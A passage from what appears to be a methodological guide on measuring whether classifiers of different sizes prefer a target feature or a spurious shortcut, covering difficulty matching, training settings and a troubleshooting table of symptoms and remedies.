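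The drawback of a fresh match is that each size trains on different data, because the company has to change the messages, for example by putting fewer words in capitals for the large classifier. The company can check whether that matters by training every size on all three versions of the messages. With 20 seeds for each of the nine combinations, this takes 180 runs. The matched combinations give the preference at equal difficulty, and the others show how strongly each size responds to a mismatch.

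Larger models often train with different settings, which can produce a trend that model size didn't cause. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that smaller batches reduce shortcut bias. Where possible, the company should keep the batch size and learning rate the same across model sizes, as well as between each model's controls and its ambiguous runs.

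According to Qiu and colleagues' analysis, a very small network may never learn the target, because neurons that have learned the spurious feature stop learning the target and take up part of the network's capacity. Running both single-goal controls on the smallest model won't reveal this, because each control trains the network on only one goal. Training the network to report each feature, on data in which both vary, would show whether it has room for both.

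None of this applies to a plain forecast of which size will behave best on the company's real messages.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Each run follows one goal almost completely, and runs differ in which | Competition during training | Count runs instead of averaging test cases, and add seeds |
| Nearly every run follows the same goal, although the solo learning times differ by only a few per cent | The learning times vary so little that a small gap decides every run | Tighten the match, and test pairs with ratios on both sides of 1 |
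| The relative codelength moves away from 1 before a preference appears | Representations change during training | Compare the single-goal controls at several checkpoints and match the whole curve |
| Two features look more equal the more often they agree in the data | The measure of difficulty includes evidence | Measure on data in which the features are independent |
| The model follows the target, but a probe still finds the spurious feature | The network kept what it learned early | Report both features after training, and test whether the preference survives further training |
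| The preference rises or falls steadily with model size | The experimenter matched the goals on one size only | Match again for each size, and train each size on every version of the data |
| The preference changes with the batch size or learning rate | The difficulty measurements used other settings | Use the same settings for the single-goal controls and the ambiguous runs |
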